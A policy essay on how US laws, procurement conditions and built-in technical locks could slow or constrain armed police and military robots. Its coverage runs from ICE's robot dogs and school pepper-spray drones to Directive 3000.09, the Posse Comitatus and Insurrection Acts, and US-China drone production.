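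Boston Dynamics' *Spot Terms and Conditions of Sale* (2025) forbid customers to use Spot as a weapon or to intimidate anyone. But a purchasing rule that bans only robots armed on delivery would allow every Spot. It would also fail to prevent coercion without weapons. In FedScoop's *ICE plans for robodogs met with concern by privacy experts*, Patrick Eddington of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, imagines agents using robot dogs to corral migrants during a chase. Kelly found that before ordering Spot, ICE had spent about $78,000 on a robot from another manufacturer that can deploy smoke bombs.

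### Ways to slow a purchase

Under Assembly Bill 481, a 2021 California law, local police and sheriffs need approval from their elected governing body to buy or keep using military equipment, which includes unarmed drones and remotely piloted ground robots. The body must find that no reasonable alternative would protect officers and civilians as well. The law required San Francisco's police to bring their robot policy to the city's supervisors in 2022. In Los Angeles, the council postponed a decision on a donated Spot robot in March 2023, then accepted it that May by 8 votes to 4. Police must explain a purchase in public to get approval, but in Los Angeles the process delayed the robot by only about two months.

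Public anger led to a longer delay in New York. The NYPD gave up its Spot robot, known as Digidog, in 2021 after objections to its cost and to surveillance, and did not bring it back until 2023. But the city did not write a separate policy for such robots in those two years, and one came only in February 2026. A council that wants its delay to be useful would do better to withhold approval until the rules are finished.

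Whoever provides the money can also attach conditions. The US Justice Department generally does not let schools spend its safety grants on drones, though it reviews requests case by case (Blad, 2026, *Drones to Stop School Shootings*). In May 2026 the House Appropriations Committee said the department should allow some of those grants to pay for "American-made, non-lethal drone systems". Florida and Georgia had already funded school drones with state money. Such conditions work only on buyers who need the grant. They would have had some influence on the Massachusetts State Police, who bought their two Spots mainly with state grants.

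Congress could stop ICE from arming robots with a budget rider, a sentence in a funding law that bars federal agencies from spending money on a stated purpose. Riders normally lapse with the annual funding law, so legislators would have a regular date to ask whether safeguards are ready, though Congress has renewed some riders for decades without much thought. A rider often covers only money "made available by this Act", and such a rider would miss the very large sum ICE received in 2025 through a separate budget law. In the summer of 2026, Congress gave the agency more than three times its annual funding, NHPR reports. Legislators would have to write a rider that covers money from every law, and most of them currently seem more interested in funding ICE than in restricting it.

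Police can also get surplus military equipment almost free from the Defense Department through the 1033 program. Obama tightened the program's terms in 2015, Trump loosened them in 2017, Biden tightened them in 2022, and Trump reversed Biden's change in 2025. A statute that took effect in January 2021 is harder to undo than these presidential changes. It bars the transfer of weaponised drones and weaponised tracked combat vehicles, but it does not mention armed robots on wheels or legs. That gap matters little today, but it could become important once the Army starts to replace its first generation of armed ground robots and has old ones to give away.

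Import bans slow purchases of machines based on where they are made. American lawmakers worry that Chinese drones could send data to China, and that China could cut off the supply. A 2023 law forbids federal agencies to buy Chinese drones, and since December 2025 it has also kept most federal grant money from paying for them. That same month, the Federal Communications Commission stopped approving new models of foreign-made drones. Florida made its police stop flying Chinese drones in 2023, then set aside money for replacements. Police may therefore have fewer drones for a while, but they end up with American ones that can do the same things, and the ban has helped the American drone industry grow.

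The Commission's order covered aircraft but not ground robots. A similar ban on ground robots might have a larger effect at first, because the Chinese company Unitree sells small robot dogs for a few thousand dollars. But it would not stop ICE from buying Spot, which Boston Dynamics says complies with the American law that limits federal purchases to goods from approved countries.

### Can a state bind federal agents?

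A city or state can decide what its own police buy, but not what ICE buys. Federal law overrides conflicting state law, and the Supreme Court has long stopped states from regulating federal operations directly. In *Johnson v. Maryland* (1920), it held that Maryland could not require a post office driver to hold a state licence. A state can sometimes prosecute a federal agent, but under *In re Neagle* (1890) and later cases, the agent is immune if federal law authorised the act and he did no more than was necessary and proper.

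The Massachusetts bill, H.5444, exempts the Defense Department but not the Department of Homeland Security, which includes ICE. Taken literally, the bill would make it a crime for an ICE agent to use an armed robot in Boston. A federal court would probably block the prosecution if the agent was carrying out authorised duties.

The bill might have more effect on the manufacturer. H.5444 would forbid anyone to make or sell an armed robot in Massachusetts, where Boston Dynamics is based. The bill's exemption for defence companies covers Defense Department contracts but not ICE contracts. However, federal contractors also have some protection from state law. In *GEO Group v. Newsom* (2022), a federal appeals court stopped California from banning private immigration detention centres, reasoning that the state was in effect controlling a federal operation. Massachusetts could answer that it was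 banning a dangerous product for nearly every buyer, and I expect lawyers would disagree about who would win. Even if Massachusetts won, ICE could order from a company in another state.

States have a stronger legal position when they refuse to help the federal government. The Supreme Court held in *Printz v. United States* (1997) that the federal government may not order state officers to carry out a federal programme. A state can therefore forbid its police to lend ICE their robots, pilots or drone footage. It can also forbid them to borrow ICE's machines, which would remove one way of avoiding a local ban.

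### What a limit would cost

A ban on armed robots gives up only the benefits that need a weapon. A limit on buying any robot also gives up the benefits that don't need one, and the evidence for those is stronger.

| Task | Does the robot need a weapon? | Evidence that it prevents injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Inspecting a tunnel, a gas leak or a suspicious package | no | long routine use, no comparison of injury rates |
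| Finding and watching an armed person | no | individual cases |
| Flying to an emergency ahead of officers | no | police figures on speed, not on injuries |
| Breaking a bomb apart | only a disrupter, aimed at the bomb | long routine use, no comparison of injury rates |
| Driving out a barricaded suspect with gas | yes | arguments from police, no published count |
| Killing a gunman whom officers cannot safely reach | yes | one case, Dallas in 2016 |
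| Stopping a school shooter within seconds | yes | simulations |

Bomb disposal is the clearest benefit. Police have used ground robots for it since the 1980s, and a bomb squad is plainly safer when a machine goes first. The case for Spot is weaker, because squads already had robots on wheels or tracks. More than 60 bomb squads and SWAT teams in the United States and Canada now use Spot, by the company's count, but Robin Murphy, a robotics researcher at Texas A&M University, told Kelly that the question is whether the extra mobility justifies the cost and complexity.

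The evidence that robots help in standoffs is mostly anecdotal. In Hyannis, Massachusetts, in 2024, a man took his mother hostage at knifepoint and fired at officers. State police sent in a Spot robot to corner him, then used tear gas and arrested him. The operator said that the robot "did its job" and that the man was stunned to see it. Perhaps it saved a life, but one case cannot show what a cheaper robot or a patient negotiator would have achieved. The robot carried no weapon, so a ban on armed robots would have allowed it. H.5444 might not, because it forbids using a robot to try to restrain a person, and a court could decide that cornering him counts. Legislators could add an exception for hostage-taking without allowing a government to use robots to clear a street.

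Evidence on drones sent ahead of officers has a different weakness, which is that it doesn't show whether fewer people get hurt. Chula Vista, California, which began such flights in 2018, publishes how fast its drones arrive and how often they make a patrol car unnecessary. These are worthwhile benefits, but the calls a drone can settle alone are probably the less dangerous ones. A drone might show officers that a reported gun is a phone, or it might bring them to confrontations they would otherwise have missed. A police department could test whether drones reduce harm by choosing at random which suitable calls get a drone first, then comparing injuries and the use of force. San Francisco's police fly drones often enough to start such a trial, but serious injuries are rare, so several cities might have to pool their results.

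The number of officers' lives robots could save is also limited. By the FBI's count, attackers killed roughly 60 to 75 American officers a year between 2021 and 2024. Many of those attacks were ambushes or began at a traffic stop or a disturbance, with no time to fetch a robot. American police have used a robot to kill a suspect once in the past ten years. They would therefore lose very little by giving up that option, even if the Dallas robot saved several officers. They would lose more by giving up robots that carry gas, but nobody can say how much until police publish how often they use them and what happens. The quarterly reports in H.5444 would not have supplied these figures, because the bill also banned the practice.

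Unarmed robots are useful now but easy to arm later, so a limit on numbers may work better than a ban on buying them. Houston, one of the largest American cities, has three Spots, and Las Vegas has one. A bomb squad needs only a handful, but a government that wanted to control streets and prisons without human enforcers would need thousands. A cap set slightly above what bomb squads and tactical teams use would preserve nearly all the benefits in the first four rows of the table, except those from drone flights, which would need a separate, higher cap. It would also make a large order illegal without anyone having to prove what the robots were for.

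### Drones against school shooters

One reason for delay is that human enforcers can hesitate. In Seoul, their hesitation helped to save the National Assembly. Police also hesitated in Uvalde, Texas, in 2022, waiting more than an hour to enter a classroom during an attack that killed 19 children and two teachers. Justin Marston, who runs Campus Guardian Angel (also called Mithril Defense), says Uvalde inspired the company's school drones (*Schools are adding pepper-spraying drones to help combat active shooters*, The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). These drones are the hardest case for a limit on armed robots, because their benefit depends on carrying a weapon and using it within seconds.

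In the summer of 2026 the company planned to equip at least nine schools: three in Florida, five in Georgia and one in Colorado. The first was Deltona High School in Florida, which has 13 boxes of three drones each. The drones cover places such as the cafeteria, the gym and several classrooms, but not the whole school, according to WTXL's *Thousands of Florida students head back to school with drones on campus*. A teacher raises the alarm with an app or a panic button. Pilots in Austin, more than a thousand miles away, then fly the drones at the attacker with strobe lights and sirens, and can spray him with pepper gel or ram him at 60 miles an hour. The company aims to reach an attacker within 15 seconds, a figure it was still giving in October (Roebuck 2026, *Could drones stop a school shooter?*).

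Fifteen seconds would be a great improvement on the minutes police usually take, since Marston says most of the shooting happens in the first two minutes. But the company has tested the drones only in simulations. The drones can break windows that have no ballistic film, but they cannot fly through closed doors, and schools teach pupils and staff to close doors during an attack. Michael Dorn, a school safety consultant, told Blad that several teachers often press their alarms at once, which makes it hard to locate an attacker before he moves. Curtis Lavarello, who leads another consultancy, fears a pilot will hit a fleeing pupil or mistake a police officer for the shooter.

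Florida will count violent incidents at its pilot schools, measure response times and ask parents, pupils and staff whether they feel safer. These measures are unlikely to show whether the drones stop a shooter. The Washington Post has recorded 435 school shootings since the Columbine attack in 1999, about 16 a year across roughly 100,000 public schools. At that rate, nine schools would together expect one shooting in about 690 years, or one in about 70 years if their risk were ten times the average. The pilot programs can reveal false alarms and breakdowns, but evidence on effectiveness will have to come from realistic drills. In these, outsiders would choose the attacker's starting point without telling the drone operators, leave some doors shut and send police officers and fleeing pupils into the same corridors. Researchers could then count how often the drones arrive in time and how often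 they hit the wrong person.

Putting drones in Florida's first three schools cost $557,000, or about $186,000 per school. Before the drones had faced an attacker, the state approved another $564,000 for the following school year. That money could have paid for measures with fewer ways to go wrong, such as better locks on outside doors, which some security consultants consider just as effective.

A few dozen drones in school corridors are no use to anyone planning a coup, but widespread adoption could make them dangerous. Marston believes that drones could one day be as common in schools as sprinklers. At Deltona's density, a thousand schools would have 39,000 of them. A private company would fly them all remotely, and its response crew had only five pilots in May 2026. Anyone who controlled that crew or hacked its network would have machines able to hurt people inside a thousand public buildings.

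States could let the current trials run and refuse to pay for more schools until the drills are done. If the drones work, legislators will find it very hard to tell parents that their children must go without them because of a more distant danger, and they probably shouldn't try. They could instead require software that keeps the drones inside the building, a switch that lets the school cut off the pilots' control of the drones, and a limit on how many schools one control room may serve. Those conditions would cost far less to write into a contract for nine schools than to add after a thousand have signed.

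## American law on military robots and their use at home

The state bills do not cover the armed forces, so any limit on military robots has to come from the federal government. The main one so far is Directive 3000.09, an internal order of the Defense Department, also called the Department of War since September 2025. The department first issued the directive in 2012 and rewrote it in January 2023. Its stated purpose is to reduce failures that could lead to unintended attacks. It therefore offers little protection against a president who deliberately sends robots to clear a legislature.

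### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The directive requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". (A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected.) The phrase has lacked a clear definition, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). A commander who has considered where a machine will go, what it will attack and what could go wrong may launch it and let it pick its own targets, without a person approving each shot. The term "autonomous weapons" is also in dispute, according to Tan's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026), which favours updating the existing definitions.

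Most autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials twice, before formal development and again before the armed forces field them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the under secretary for research at the first and the under secretary for acquisition at the second. Among other things, they check that the weapon will finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended or, if it can't, will stop or request an operator's input. The deputy secretary of defense can waive this review in cases of "urgent military need", but not the separate legal review.

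Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from senior review. The exemptions also cover some supervised autonomous weapons that shoot down missiles aimed at bases, ships and vehicles, and some that use non-lethal means, such as jamming, against equipment. Autonomous weapons that target people are not exempt, so a robot that chose whom to gas in a crowd would need review. In that respect the directive is broader than San Francisco's ban on deadly force. But a robot that a soldier steers by remote control needs no senior review, whatever weapon it carries.

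The directive also sets no limit on where the armed forces may use an approved weapon. A large change in a weapon's intended targets or surroundings can require a new review, and moving it from a foreign battlefield to an American street ought to count as such a change. But the president appoints both under secretaries, and the deputy secretary could waive the review.

Forethought points out that the directive "could be rescinded at any point". It is an order from the department's leaders to their subordinates, so the leaders can replace it without a vote in Congress. A 2023 law requires the secretary to notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of changing it, but does not let them veto the change.

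On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the department to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI and to produce an updated directive within 90 days, according to *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026). The deadline was 3 September. It is unclear whether the department has issued a new version, so the 2023 rules may no longer be in force.

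### The Senate committee's rules

Five days after Trump's order, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved its draft of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2027, the annual law that sets policy for the armed forces. Congress has passed one every year for more than six decades. Forethought recommends using it to limit military AI, because legislators can add provisions to it that would have difficulty passing as separate bills.

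The committee's text would require the department to "ensure personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgment", the same wording as the directive. Weapons would also have to let commanders and operators exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". According to the Arms Control Association, this means operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, interrupt or end its attack, and take manual control if something fails. The weapon would have to record how it selected targets and send operators enough data to monitor it. The text would also write the existing review process into law and create a central record of failures and near misses.

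The Pentagon's testing office would have to check that these weapons work in realistic conditions, although the department has asked in its budget request to cut the office's funding by two-thirds. The Association describes only one categorical ban, on using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". The committee otherwise largely endorses autonomous weapons and urges the department to "maximize uses" of the technology.

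Most of the text comes from a bill by Democratic Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and substantial parts come from another by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam, also Democrats. The committee's Republican majority accepted the text, so rules of this kind have at least some support in both parties. The Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic had already drawn Congress's attention to the subject.

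O'Shaughnessy and Oyer say Kelly's amendment would put Directive 3000.09 into law. They think it would effectively override Trump's order by preventing the Pentagon from removing people from the "kill chain", the steps between finding a target and destroying it. That seems too strong. A statute would stop a defense secretary from abolishing the directive's standard on their own, but the standard has never required a person at every step, and the Pentagon could still argue that fewer people were appropriate.

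None of this would stop the armed forces from using robots against people inside the country. President Yoon was exercising human judgement when he sent soldiers to the National Assembly, but he needed many people to cooperate. A commander with 1,000 armed robots needs the cooperation of 1,000 operators if each controls one robot, but only 20 if each supervises 50. Both arrangements could meet the Senate's requirements.

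The rule on manual control might even help a plotter. If engineers had trained a robot to refuse illegal orders, an operator loyal to the plotter could switch to manual control and carry out the order himself. The records of target selection would be more useful, because an officer who expects a trial may hesitate. But they would help only if investigators outside the officer's chain of command could obtain them.

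The weapons would have to comply with international law, the law of armed conflict, treaties, rules of engagement and department policy. As the Association quotes it, the list omits the Constitution and the federal statutes that limit soldiers' role in policing. Those apply anyway, but the omission suggests the drafters were thinking about wars abroad. The Association says rival bills from other Democratic senators contained more specific protections against domestic surveillance.

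### Where the defence bill stands

The committee approved the bill by 18 votes to 9, but it is not law. Kelly himself voted against it because of its cost and the war with Iran. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026) reports that the full Senate voted 50 to 46 on 14 July to take it up, short of the 60 votes needed. Democrats blocked it to protest the administration's handling of the war, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections*.

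The House passed its own version on 22 July by 216 to 212. It also voted to attach stricter voter identification requirements, which Senate Republican leaders said they lacked the votes to pass, according to *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (Lee, 2026). Negotiators would have to reconcile the two versions. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) describes the House as friendlier to industry and the Senate as sometimes more rigid. The Senate's rules on autonomous weapons could therefore disappear even if a defence bill passes.

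Legis1 reported that the Senate had taken no further step by 1 September, and there is no record of a final bill since. In early December, Senate leaders were trying to finish a separate bill to keep the government funded after 11 December. Limits on money for the Iran war were again the main obstacle, according to *Government Shutdown Talks Stall Over Iran War Funding Limits* (Henderson, 2026).

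The defence bill is normally late. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress has enacted it an average of 45 days after the fiscal year begins on 1 October. Congress has sometimes had to override a president's veto to do so. By the middle of November, this year's bill was already later than average. If this Congress does not finish the bill before the next one convenes in January 2027, both versions will lapse and their supporters will have to start again.

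### Proposals from outside Congress

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an AI policy group, wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. Operational commanders could waive the rule, and it would not apply to defensive systems that must react faster. ARI reasons that people who supervise fast machines tend to trust them and approve every action the machines recommend, so a minimum time would at least give people a chance to notice an error.

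Five seconds to review each attack may help an operator who wants to avoid killing the wrong person, but it does much less to restrain a government that has chosen an operator willing to approve its attacks. At that rate, one person could approve 720 attacks in an hour.

ARI's second proposal would have more effect on timing. Before the department awarded a contract, an AI system would have to meet standards for privacy, robustness, human oversight, verification and explainability. A standard document would list the system's training data, known failures and appropriate uses. ARI argues that Congress should act early because procurement programmes gain supporters and commanders come to depend on the weapons they have. This is a good argument for putting any kind of condition on purchase.

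Certification could also limit domestic use. ARI warns that targeting software can make confident mistakes when its surroundings differ from its training data. Software trained on a foreign battlefield might perform badly in Chicago, so a certificate could restrict it to places where testers had shown it works. But the restriction would protect Americans only until someone trained a version on American cities.

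In October 2026 the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged legislators to use the same defence bill to protect safety, ethics and the department's legal obligations as it develops military AI. Those obligations include the laws on using soldiers at home, which are weaker than many people assume.

### When soldiers may act as police

The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 makes it a crime to use "any part of" the Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force or Space Force to enforce the law, unless the Constitution or an act of Congress expressly allows it. (A *posse comitatus* was a group of citizens summoned to help a sheriff.) The maximum sentence is two years in prison. Courts have generally read the Act to bar soldiers from directly taking part in policing, such as by making arrests, but to allow them to give advice and technical support.

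A soldier who sends a robot to arrest someone is taking part in an arrest, so the Act should apply to him. It is less clear whether the Act applies if the Army lends the robot to ICE and an ICE agent operates it. In *United States v. Red Feather* (1975), which concerned military help during the siege of Wounded Knee, a federal judge held that the Act restricted the direct use of troops but did not stop the armed forces from supplying equipment. Equipment borrowed in the 1970s still needed many people to drive it and do the police work when they arrived, but a borrowed robot might soon do much of that work itself.

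The Act also does not cover the National Guard when it serves under a state governor, though it does apply once the president takes a Guard unit into federal service. Washington, DC, has no governor and its Guard answers to the president, but the Justice Department has long held that the Act does not bind that Guard when it acts as a local militia. This gap matters because a plotter who wanted to stop Congress from voting would need force in Washington first.

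Enforcement of the Posse Comitatus Act is slow and mostly controlled by the president. Prosecutions are extremely rare, and federal prosecutors work for the executive branch. States can sue, as California did after Trump sent Guard troops and Marines to Los Angeles in June 2025. A federal judge ruled that September that the administration had broken the Act, but an appeals court then put his order on hold. The ruling came about three months after the deployment, whereas President Yoon's attempt to stop South Korea's National Assembly from voting was over in less than three hours.

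The biggest exception is the Insurrection Act, a group of laws that Congress passed between 1792 and 1871. It lets the president use the armed forces at home when a state asks for help against an insurrection. The president may also act without a request when he considers that unlawful obstruction or rebellion makes it impracticable to enforce federal law through the courts, or when violence deprives people of constitutional rights that their state cannot or will not protect. He must first issue a proclamation ordering the insurgents to disperse, but he can do this quickly.

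Presidents have used this power for good purposes. Dwight Eisenhower sent soldiers to Little Rock, Arkansas, in 1957 so that Black pupils could attend a school that the governor had tried to keep white. But the law also gives a president who wants to abuse the power a great deal of freedom. In *Martin v. Mott* (1827) the Supreme Court held that the decision to call out the militia under an earlier law belonged to the president alone. The present Act requires no vote in Congress and sets no time limit. One section, which dates from 1871, allows the president to suppress an insurrection with the militia, the armed forces "or by any other means", a phrase that could easily be read to include robots.

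The Insurrection Act is an exception to the Posse Comitatus Act, which otherwise restricts the use of soldiers as police. Once a president has validly invoked it, soldiers cannot refuse to deploy on Posse Comitatus grounds. They can still refuse specific illegal orders, such as an order to shoot peaceful protesters, or carry out lawful orders with restraint. Much then depends on how soldiers act in the street, where robots would replace them.

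The lawmakers who wrote older laws also assumed that force requires people to be present. It is a federal crime for an officer or official to station "any troops or armed men" at a polling place, except to repel armed enemies of the United States. A court would have to decide whether this law covers an armed robot whose operator is in another state.

Congress could close these gaps. The Constitution gives it power to make rules for the armed forces and to provide for calling out the militia. Congress also granted the president's authority under the Insurrection Act and can narrow it. An effective ban on armed robots would have to apply even when the president invokes that act. It would also have to cover remotely steered robots as well as autonomous ones, the National Guard under any commander, and machines lent to civilian agencies. A president might still claim an inherent power to protect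 federal buildings and staff, and courts have never settled how far that power goes. But the president would then have to defend using a particular weapon that a statute clearly forbids, which is harder than winning a dispute over what counts as an insurrection.

### Limits built into the machines

A statute works only if people obey it, but Forethought lists limits that would be built into the robots: geographic limits, approval by several people, and a cap on how many robots one person can command. Forethought proposes these in a single line and leaves the difficult details to others.

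A geographic limit would make the robot compare its position with a map and lock its weapon inside the United States. Enemies abroad often jam or fake satellite signals, so designers must decide what the robot should do when it can't tell where it is. Locking the weapon would let an enemy disarm the robot with a jammer, but leaving it unlocked would let a plotter in Washington use a jammer to get around the limit. Designers could instead keep robots locked by default and unlock them for a fixed period when they go abroad. A robot that lost its signal in battle would keep working until the period ran out, while a robot in a depot at home would stay locked. Someone would still be able to issue unlocking codes or install software without the lock.

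That makes approval by several people important. Cryptographers have known since the 1970s how to divide a key so that unlocking a system requires, for example, any three of its five holders. The difficulty is choosing the rule. Suppose each holder has a 30% chance (an invented figure) of obeying an illegal order, and that they decide independently.

| Rule | Chance that an illegal order succeeds | Chance of enough holders in a real emergency, if each is available 90% of the time |
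|---|---|---|
| One holder | 30% | 90% |
| All of three holders | 3% | 73% |
| Any three of five holders | 16% | 99% |

Requiring all three gives much better protection against a coup, but the government would be unable to unlock the robots in more than a quarter of genuine emergencies. That may be acceptable while human soldiers are still available, but it would be much less so once robots had replaced most of the army. Congress would therefore find a strict rule easier to pass now than later.

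The calculation also assumes that the holders decide independently, which they would not do if the president appointed them all. In America's nuclear forces, for example, two officers must act together to launch a missile, but their job is to confirm that the order is authentic, and neither can formally veto the president's decision. For domestic use, the holders would need to draw their authority from separate sources, as a federal judge, the governor of the affected state and congressional leaders from both parties would.

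A cap would limit how many robots accept orders from any one person. With a 1% cap, a plotter would need at least ten commanders to reach the 10% that Davidson thinks might be enough, and each could refuse or warn somebody. The president would remain commander-in-chief but would have to give his orders through those commanders.

The Pentagon is bringing its drone operations closer together. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026 (Vincent, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026). Two months later the department set near-term deadlines for organising it (Vincent, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026). The Senate committee had recommended a similar command in its draft. A single command is a sensible way to train people and make different drones work together, and it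 need not let one officer direct them all. But if one office controls the software updates for every robot, whoever controls that office may be able to remove the cap, the map and the need for several keys.

The same applies to software that gives orders. Forethought notes that no specific rules cover the military's general-purpose AI systems, which could eventually command whole battalions. Ten commanders who pass on instructions from the same AI system provide less protection than ten who decide for themselves.

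### Delaying robots or shaping them

Most of these measures would change how the armed forces build and use robots without doing much to delay their arrival.

| Measure | Would it prevent use against people at home? | Would it delay deployment? |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | no | by the length of the reviews, for most autonomous weapons |
| Senate committee's rules | no | by the length of reviews and testing |
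| ARI's five-second rule | no | no |
| ARI's certification | no | yes, until the system passes |
| Posse Comitatus Act | sometimes, but with large exceptions | no |
| Geographic lock | yes, while nobody removes it | only if Congress makes it a condition of fielding |
| Approval by several people | makes it harder | only if Congress makes it a condition of fielding |
| Cap on one person's command | makes it harder | only if Congress makes it a condition of fielding |

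Congress could delay armed robots by refusing to fund their deployment until independent testers had tried and failed to defeat the robots' technical locks. The delay would end when the safeguards were ready rather than on a fixed date, which would give the department and its suppliers a reason to finish them.

The condition would also delay robots meant for foreign wars. This would be a military disadvantage, which is why Forethought prefers safeguards that do not significantly slow adoption. A department under pressure might approve a weak lock, so the testers would have to report to Congress as well as to the secretary. Robots that the armed forces already owned would also need the locks, because otherwise the units that received robots first would be the obvious choice for a plotter.

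Congress could add some protection without waiting for new software by requiring the armed forces to store robots in the United States separately from their ammunition, in depots under different commanders. A unit going abroad would collect both before it left. Anyone plotting to use the robots at home would need guards at both depots to open the gates, and drivers to bring the robots and ammunition together.

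## What a slower military programme would cost against China

If Congress refused to field armed robots until their safeguards worked, it would keep them out of foreign wars as well as off American streets. How far this would set the military back depends on how fast the Pentagon would have fielded them anyway, and its record is poor. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler 2026), published in August by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, looks for the reasons, using autonomous drones as its case. Jake Steckler, a former Army aviation officer who now works at GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, drew on his own service and on interviews with people in the Pentagon, the Ukrainian armed forces, defence companies and universities. Such people know how programmes go wrong, but we can't tell from their accounts how typical each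 failure is, and Steckler doesn't estimate the total delay.

### Delays that exist already

Steckler finds eight kinds of barrier: technical limits, military culture, bureaucracy, politics, weak industry, testing, the difficulty of fitting new weapons into units, and the need for human approval. Most programmes face several at once. The Biden administration launched the Replicator Initiative in 2023 to deliver thousands of autonomous systems within two years. By the August 2025 deadline, it had delivered only hundreds, most of them Switchblades, a flying munition that costs about $100,000 and had performed poorly in Ukraine. Replicator had no budget of its own, so it depended on the armed services' money and contracts, and a committee of the services chose the aircraft. Weak American manufacturing also slowed it.

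The Army began pairing Apache helicopters with Shadow drones in 2014 and continued until 2025, although the drones couldn't fly in weather that the helicopters could handle and some units left them behind when they deployed. The Army named Steckler's squadron its top aviation battalion in 2021, partly for its commitment to the pairing. Testing can also take years. The Navy signed a contract for the Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter, in 2012, and it flew a year later, but the Navy did not clear it for operations until 2019 and decided to give it up in 2024. Even finished software may go unused. During the fighting with Yemen's Houthis in 2024, a warship's captain put off installing an AI update because of doubts about relying on it in combat.

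The exception is LUCAS, a cheap attack drone copied from Iran's Shahed. SpektreWorks, a company with perhaps fifteen employees, won a $30 million contract for it in summer 2025, and it was flying in combat less than a year later. The Pentagon can evidently move fast when a weapon is simple and based on a proven design.

Existing delays push back the year in which robots could replace human enforcers, without any new law. A legal condition would add to those delays only if the work it required finished after everything else. Suppose, with invented figures, that building factories, training troops and rewriting doctrine takes six years, while designing and testing the locks takes four. The robots would enter service in year six if engineers started on the locks now, but in year ten if they waited until the robots were ready. With an early start, the condition would bring the safeguards forward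 without delaying the robots.

The existing delays may not last, though. Steckler expects that in a total war with a rival such as China, political resistance and bureaucracy would give way first, while shortages of parts and factories would persist for years. A war scare could therefore shorten the time available for safeguards just when a president had the best excuse to use emergency powers at home.

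### What autonomy adds in Ukraine

Ukraine produces hundreds of thousands of drones a month and uses roughly 9,000 a day. Most are small aircraft that a pilot steers through a camera, and their strength is their low price and large numbers. Software mainly helps in the last part of the flight, when terminal guidance keeps a drone heading for the target its pilot selected, even after a jammer cuts the radio link.

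According to a March 2025 report from the think tank CSIS, which Steckler cites, AI-assisted navigation raises the share of drones that reach their target from 10–20% to around 70–80%, though their strikes are still often imprecise. At the midpoints of those ranges, getting 100 drones to their targets takes about 670 launches without AI-assisted navigation and 130 with it. One Ukrainian company sells a guidance module for $300.

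Full autonomy has added much less. Every unmanned system in Ukraine still needed at least one pilot when Steckler wrote, and the country trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025. In January 2026, the head of the company that makes the $300 module called the state of swarming, in which drones coordinate with one another, "overstated". Small drones can't carry the computers and sensors that better software needs. The best object-detection models that run on such devices perform about 30% worse than laboratory versions. Many units have avoided jamming more simply, by connecting the drone to its pilot with a fibre-optic cable.

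A rule requiring a pilot for every drone would preserve much of what has worked in Ukraine, and an army with 50,000 pilots would still have 50,000 people who can refuse an order. But a ruler would depend less on human enforcers than before. Guidance software lets each pilot get about five times as many drones to their targets, so the same amount of force would require fewer willing pilots. Better chips will probably reduce that number further.

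### Production in America and China

The Pentagon aims to buy more than 200,000 small drones by 2027, most of them one-way attack drones, which destroy themselves when they strike. It ordered about 30,000 after a first competition and planned to buy about 60,000 more after a second, according to *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest 'Gauntlet' for Drone Dominance Program* (Harper, 2026). At the rate Ukraine now uses drones, the first order would last less than four days and the full 200,000 about three weeks. But the drones are improving quickly. Only 24% flew 10 kilometres in the first competition, while in the second, later the same year, all eleven models that officials tested over long distances flew 15 kilometres.

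Fewer attack drones have reached troops than some announcements suggest. In November the Pentagon announced a "massive surge" of unmanned and counter-drone systems for Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, in a statement published by Seapower Magazine as *DRPM-UxS Delivers Over 25,000 Autonomous and C-UAS Systems to CENTCOM AOR* (2026). The deliveries cost about $782 million. More than 24,000 of the systems were defences against drones, and only about 1,300 were attack drones, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Unit Delivers Over 25,000 Drones and Counter-Drone Systems to CENTCOM* (2026). The Air Force wants 500 drone wingmen, large aircraft that fly alongside fighter jets, by 2032, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force plans to field 500 CCA drones by 2032* (2026).

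Money for drones is growing from a low base. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*, a summary of its spending bill, lists $6.2 billion for drones and counter-drone systems, about 0.6% of a total of nearly $1.1 trillion. Like Steckler, the committee criticises the "lagging pace" at which the armed forces buy new technology and their slow use of lessons from recent wars, in its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*.

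China's advantage is in manufacturing. Chinese drones make up over 80% of the world market and 90% of the American commercial market, according to Steckler, and American producers depend on China for batteries and rare earth minerals. Chinese companies also shipped about 95% of the world's humanoid robots in 2025, according to a bank's estimate cited in *From dance floor to war* (Baptista 2026). Unitree sells a robot dog for $1,600, a small fraction of the price of a Spot, though Spot is much more capable. *How US military funding propelled China's robot dogs* (Martina 2026) reports that Unitree based its most successful designs on research the US Army helped fund.

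These mostly commercial figures don't show how many military drones China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) has bought or how well its soldiers use them. America and its allies still dominate the advanced chips that let drones process images on board. But in a long war, a country that already makes most of the world's drones could replace its losses faster than one that has to build factories first.

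### Chinese robots on duty and on display

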